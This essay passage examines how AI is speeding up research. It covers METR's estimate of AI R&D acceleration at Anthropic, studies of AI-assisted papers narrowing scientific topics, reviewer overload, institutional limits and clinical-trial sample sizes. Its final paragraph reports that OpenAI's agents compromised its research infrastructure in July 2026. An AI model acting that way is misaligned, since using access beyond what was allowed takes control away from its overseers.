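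For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also examined whether faster work at Anthropic leads to better models. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. By the speed-up formula, a project can go 1.9 times as fast only if AI affects at least 1 − 1/1.9, or 47%, of the work that determines its length, which a tool that only read papers could not do.

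The estimate is uncertain, for reasons Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

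Even so, this is the best evidence that AI can speed up a whole research process and not just some of its tasks. It comes from general-purpose models and from AI research, which is an unusually favourable case. AI research has three advantages that a team studying sleep in older adults lacks: its experiments run on computers, a benchmark can score the result within hours, and the company that does the research also decides whether to use it.

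### More papers on fewer topics

Outside AI companies, the clearest effect so far is on the number of papers. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; final version published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify natural science papers that had used AI. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, the team analysed 41.3 million papers and found large differences between scientists who use AI and those who don't. The users' output of papers was 3.02 times as high and their citation count 4.85 times as high, and they began leading research 1.4 years sooner.

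AI can't be responsible for all of the threefold gap in publications. Scientists in rich laboratories with large datasets are more likely to use AI, and they would probably publish more than others even without it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched AlphaFold users with similar researchers and found that the users published only about 2.5% more papers. The two studies cover different fields and tools, but the contrast suggests that much of the gap comes from differences in who adopts AI.

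The same study found that AI adoption reduced the range of topics that scientists study by 4.63%. To measure this, Hao and colleagues turned papers into vectors, as search tools do, and compared how widely the vectors were spread. Engagement between scientists also fell by 22%. They attribute this to AI drawing researchers to subjects that already have plenty of data. These findings give some support to Messeri and Crockett's prediction that AI will narrow what scientists study.

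Since the papers go back to 1980, most of the AI in them is ordinary machine learning, and only the most recent could have used large language models. The narrowing is therefore mainly an effect of narrow systems. It fits the conditions under which such systems have made discoveries, because scientists whose tools need abundant data have a good reason to choose problems that have it. This choice may be reasonable, since those problems may be the ones where progress is now possible, but it becomes a mistake if it draws researchers away from important problems with little data. AlphaFold's effect on neglected proteins suggests that the narrowing is not inevitable.

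Language models have more directly affected how many papers scientists write. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, papers that scientists post before peer review. They inferred from the text which authors had begun to use a language model, then compared each author's output before and after with that of similar authors who had not. Adopters' output rose by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on the field and the author's background.

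The before-and-after design controls for fixed differences between people, such as talent or a richer laboratory, but not for other changes that happen around the time someone starts using a language model. For example, a scientist who has just finished a large project may both start using a language model and publish several papers. The largest increases were among researchers in Asia, many of whom write in a second language, so part of the growth is probably sound research that used to take longer to write up.

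A more worrying effect is that writing style becomes a less reliable guide to quality. Complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but Kusumegi and colleagues found that among papers written with language models, it was a sign of a worse one. Suppose 20 of 100 manuscripts are strong, and an editor with little time looks first at the polished ones. If 15 of the strong manuscripts and 20 of the weak ones are polished, 43% of the editor's selection is strong. If a language model polishes all 100, the editor's selection is no better than a random one, at 20%. The editor then takes longer to find the strong manuscripts, even though the research is no worse.

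Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who used language models cited more varied work, including more books and more recent, less-cited papers. This finding is more hopeful than those of Hao and colleagues. A scientist can therefore read more widely with AI while the field concentrates on fewer topics.

### The load on reviewers

Authors save time when they write with AI, but reviewers and readers do much of the checking. An author who skips verification may save time even if authors, reviewers and readers together spend more time than before.

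Invented references show that this already happens. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 of them in 51 papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had accepted for 2025, or about 1% of the accepted papers it scanned. In the abstract for UMass' *Research in the AI Era Seminar*, Yian Yin, who worked with Kusumegi on the study of preprints, lists invented content in the scientific record among the effects of language models. An invented reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong, but neither the authors nor the reviewers did the quick search that would have exposed it, so they may also have skipped checks that take longer.

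Conferences are also receiving far more papers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* forecast between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. The new rules limit each author to five papers and require a video of an author explaining the work. The public list nevertheless contains 1,665 papers. If each paper needs three reviews and the 99 programme committee members write them all, each member's load rises from about 24 reviews to about 50.

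Other conferences have seen similar growth. Submissions to SODA rose by 50% in a year and those to ITCS by 66%, while submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000. At three reviews per paper and four hours per review, reviewing 60,000 papers would take 720,000 hours, or about 360 years of full-time work.

Some of this growth is good. AI has recently overturned several basic assumptions in theoretical computer science, and a field should produce more papers after that. ICLR was also growing before agents could write papers. But the organisers worry that people can now submit a solution to an important problem without understanding it, so they can't answer questions about it or suggest what to do next. That makes the paper less useful to other researchers even if the proof is correct.

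Checking can be a burden even for the strongest AI developers. On October 6, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results, many with formal versions. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument, and revised fourteen others. The errors were found quickly, partly because OpenAI had published the results in a form others could examine, but an error in a clinical review could go unnoticed for years.

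AI can do some of the reviewing. STOC allows reviewers to use language models to check proofs and search for earlier work, but expects people to make the judgement. Narrow software could confirm that every reference exists before a paper reaches a reviewer. Neither tool will help much with deciding which of 1,665 papers deserve attention, since that depends on what researchers in the field consider important.

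### Organisations and the pace of change

Peer review is one of many human institutions that a result has to pass through. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than progress in its capabilities will. They describe AI as a transformative technology, but say that hospitals, universities and regulators have to change how they work before a new capability does much good, and that this takes time however capable the technology is.

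Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their examples include a tool from the medical software company Epic, meant to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals that have had this experience will want evidence from their own wards before they trust the next tool, and collecting it takes months.

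The opposing view is that sufficiently advanced AI would remove such limits. Kapoor and colleagues call this technological determinism and link it to AI executives who predict a century of progress within a few years, as Amodei does for biology. A general system could, for example, design faster trials, prepare the documents regulators ask for, and coordinate the participating hospitals. It could also find treatments so effective that a small trial would be enough to prove they work. On this view, the bottlenecks look fixed only because people imagine adding a narrow tool to an otherwise unchanged process.

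The two sides disagree more about what would change the limits than about whether they can change. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, describes an example from Kapoor and colleagues in which AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want people to ask whether the trial process could be redesigned. In 2020, the first COVID-19 vaccines went from a genetic sequence to authorisation in under a year because companies overlapped the phases of their trials and governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew the results. High infection rates also helped. This took money, urgency and regulators willing to work differently, but not a machine with human-level intelligence.

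### What more intelligence could speed up

It helps to separate the bottlenecks, because they differ in how much a more intelligent system could do about them.

| Bottleneck | What greater intelligence could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, coding and analysis | Most of the work | Checking the output |
| Poor choice of candidates | Choose better ones, if the right data exist | Testing them |
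| Peer review | Check proofs, references and calculations | Deciding what matters |
| Size of clinical trials | Design trials that need fewer patients | Recruiting and treating the rest |
| Slow biological processes | Very little | Waiting |
| Funding, approval and trust | Supply better evidence and paperwork | Other people's decisions |

Clinical trials show how a bottleneck can shrink without disappearing. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in sleep of d standard deviations at the usual 5% level of significance. The number of people they need in each group is approximately:

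n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

To detect an improvement in sleep of 0.2 standard deviations, the trial needs 392 people per group. Measuring everyone's sleep before the trial and adjusting for it could reduce that number. If sleep before and after has a correlation of r, the number is multiplied by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.7 reduces it to about 200. A more intelligent system might find other predictors and reduce it further. But a trial of whether walking still helps after six months must last at least six months. A system could look for an early sign that predicts the later benefit, but people would first need to run long trials to know whether it is reliable.

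Missing data are a similar limit. Reasoning can't supply sleep data from a trial that nobody ran, although it can help researchers choose the next one. Computing power similarly limits AI research. In its September report, OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease, and expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Better algorithms can get more out of the same chips, so intelligence helps more with this limit than with waiting for patients.

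Trust is the least predictable of these limits, because more capable systems can give people reasons to slow down. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. It restored the service with new restrictions that made researchers reorganise their work. A tool that could only search for and summarise papers would not have required those precautions.
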